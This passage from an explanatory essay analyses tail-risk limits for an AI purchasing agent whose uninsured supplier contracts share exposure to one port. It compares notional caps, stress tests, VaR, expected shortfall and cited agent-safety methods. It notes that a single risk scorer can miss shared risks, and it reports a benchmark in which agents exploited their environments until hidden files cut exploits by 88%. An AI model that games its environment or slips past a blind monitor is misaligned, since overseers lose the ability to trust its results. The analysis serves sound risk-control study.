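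| 97.5% expected shortfall | $31 million | $6.4 million |
| Loss if the port closes | $199 million | $4 million |
| Total uninsured exposure | $200 million | $200 million |

A $10 million notional limit on total exposure allows two contracts, regardless of what causes the failures or how likely anyone thinks they are. UBS had no such limit on most of its super-senior business. Armstrong and Brigo's result on expected shortfall assumes that a trader can buy unlimited quantities at the quoted price, and a notional limit prevents this.

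This would cost the company about $190,000 a week on average, because it would reject the 40 independent contracts, which together lose more than $10 million only about once in 1,800 weeks. A cap on each port and each supplier would allow those contracts, but only if the company knows which suppliers depend on the same thing.

Testing the portfolio against a port closure reveals the $199 million loss on the first day, without anyone having to estimate its probability. If the company caps the loss in this scenario at $10 million, the agent can have two contracts through the port and 38 elsewhere. But suppose the other 38 suppliers all depend on one canal that nobody included in the list of stress scenarios. A canal closure would cost about $189 million. The portfolio would still meet the $10 million cap, and it would also pass the VaR limit because the chance that either the port or the canal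 closes is 0.8%.

Expected shortfall correctly ranks the port portfolio as more dangerous, but a $10 million limit on it still allows 12 port contracts, which could lose almost $60 million. As with the put seller, a model that badly underestimates the risk makes the limit ineffective. If the model puts the weekly chance of a loss at 0.01%, each contract's expected shortfall becomes a gain of $5,000, and the agent can take all 40. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses scarce tail samples by extrapolating from losses above a high threshold, but the port contracts produce no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

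*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) describes how to choose the combination of AI agents with the lowest VaR for violations of safety, fairness and privacy requirements. Its method divides the permitted probability among the agents and adds up the shares. In the purchasing case, each contract would use 0.4 percentage points of the permitted 1%, so the agent could have only two contracts, even if they shared a port. The agent would no longer be rewarded for concentrating its contracts, but a single contract with a possible loss of $500 million would still pass.

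*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) limits the tail of the risk scores that an agent accumulates over a multi-step task. With four language models, the method produced much smaller tails than the alternatives. The comparison used the same risk scorer throughout, so it can't reveal a danger that the scorer misses. For example, a scorer that rated each uninsured contract separately would miss the risk they share through the port.

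Independent measurement means that someone other than the agent supplies the probabilities and checks the positions. Thaman's benchmark calculates the correct results where the agent can't reach them. Simple changes to the environment, such as hiding files the agent did not need, cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing task success. In the purchasing case, the company could take data on port closures and shipping routes from outside records, so that whether the risk is counted no longer depends on the agent's own 26 weeks of data.

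Those records would still leave a lot of doubt. Ten years of data from one such port would include no closure about 12% of the time. Ten years of data from ten similar, independent ports would give an estimated weekly chance of closure of about 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. An uninsured contract that saves $15,000 a week breaks even at 0.3%, so even this much data could not reliably show that it loses money. The company would do better to base the cap on the largest loss it can afford.
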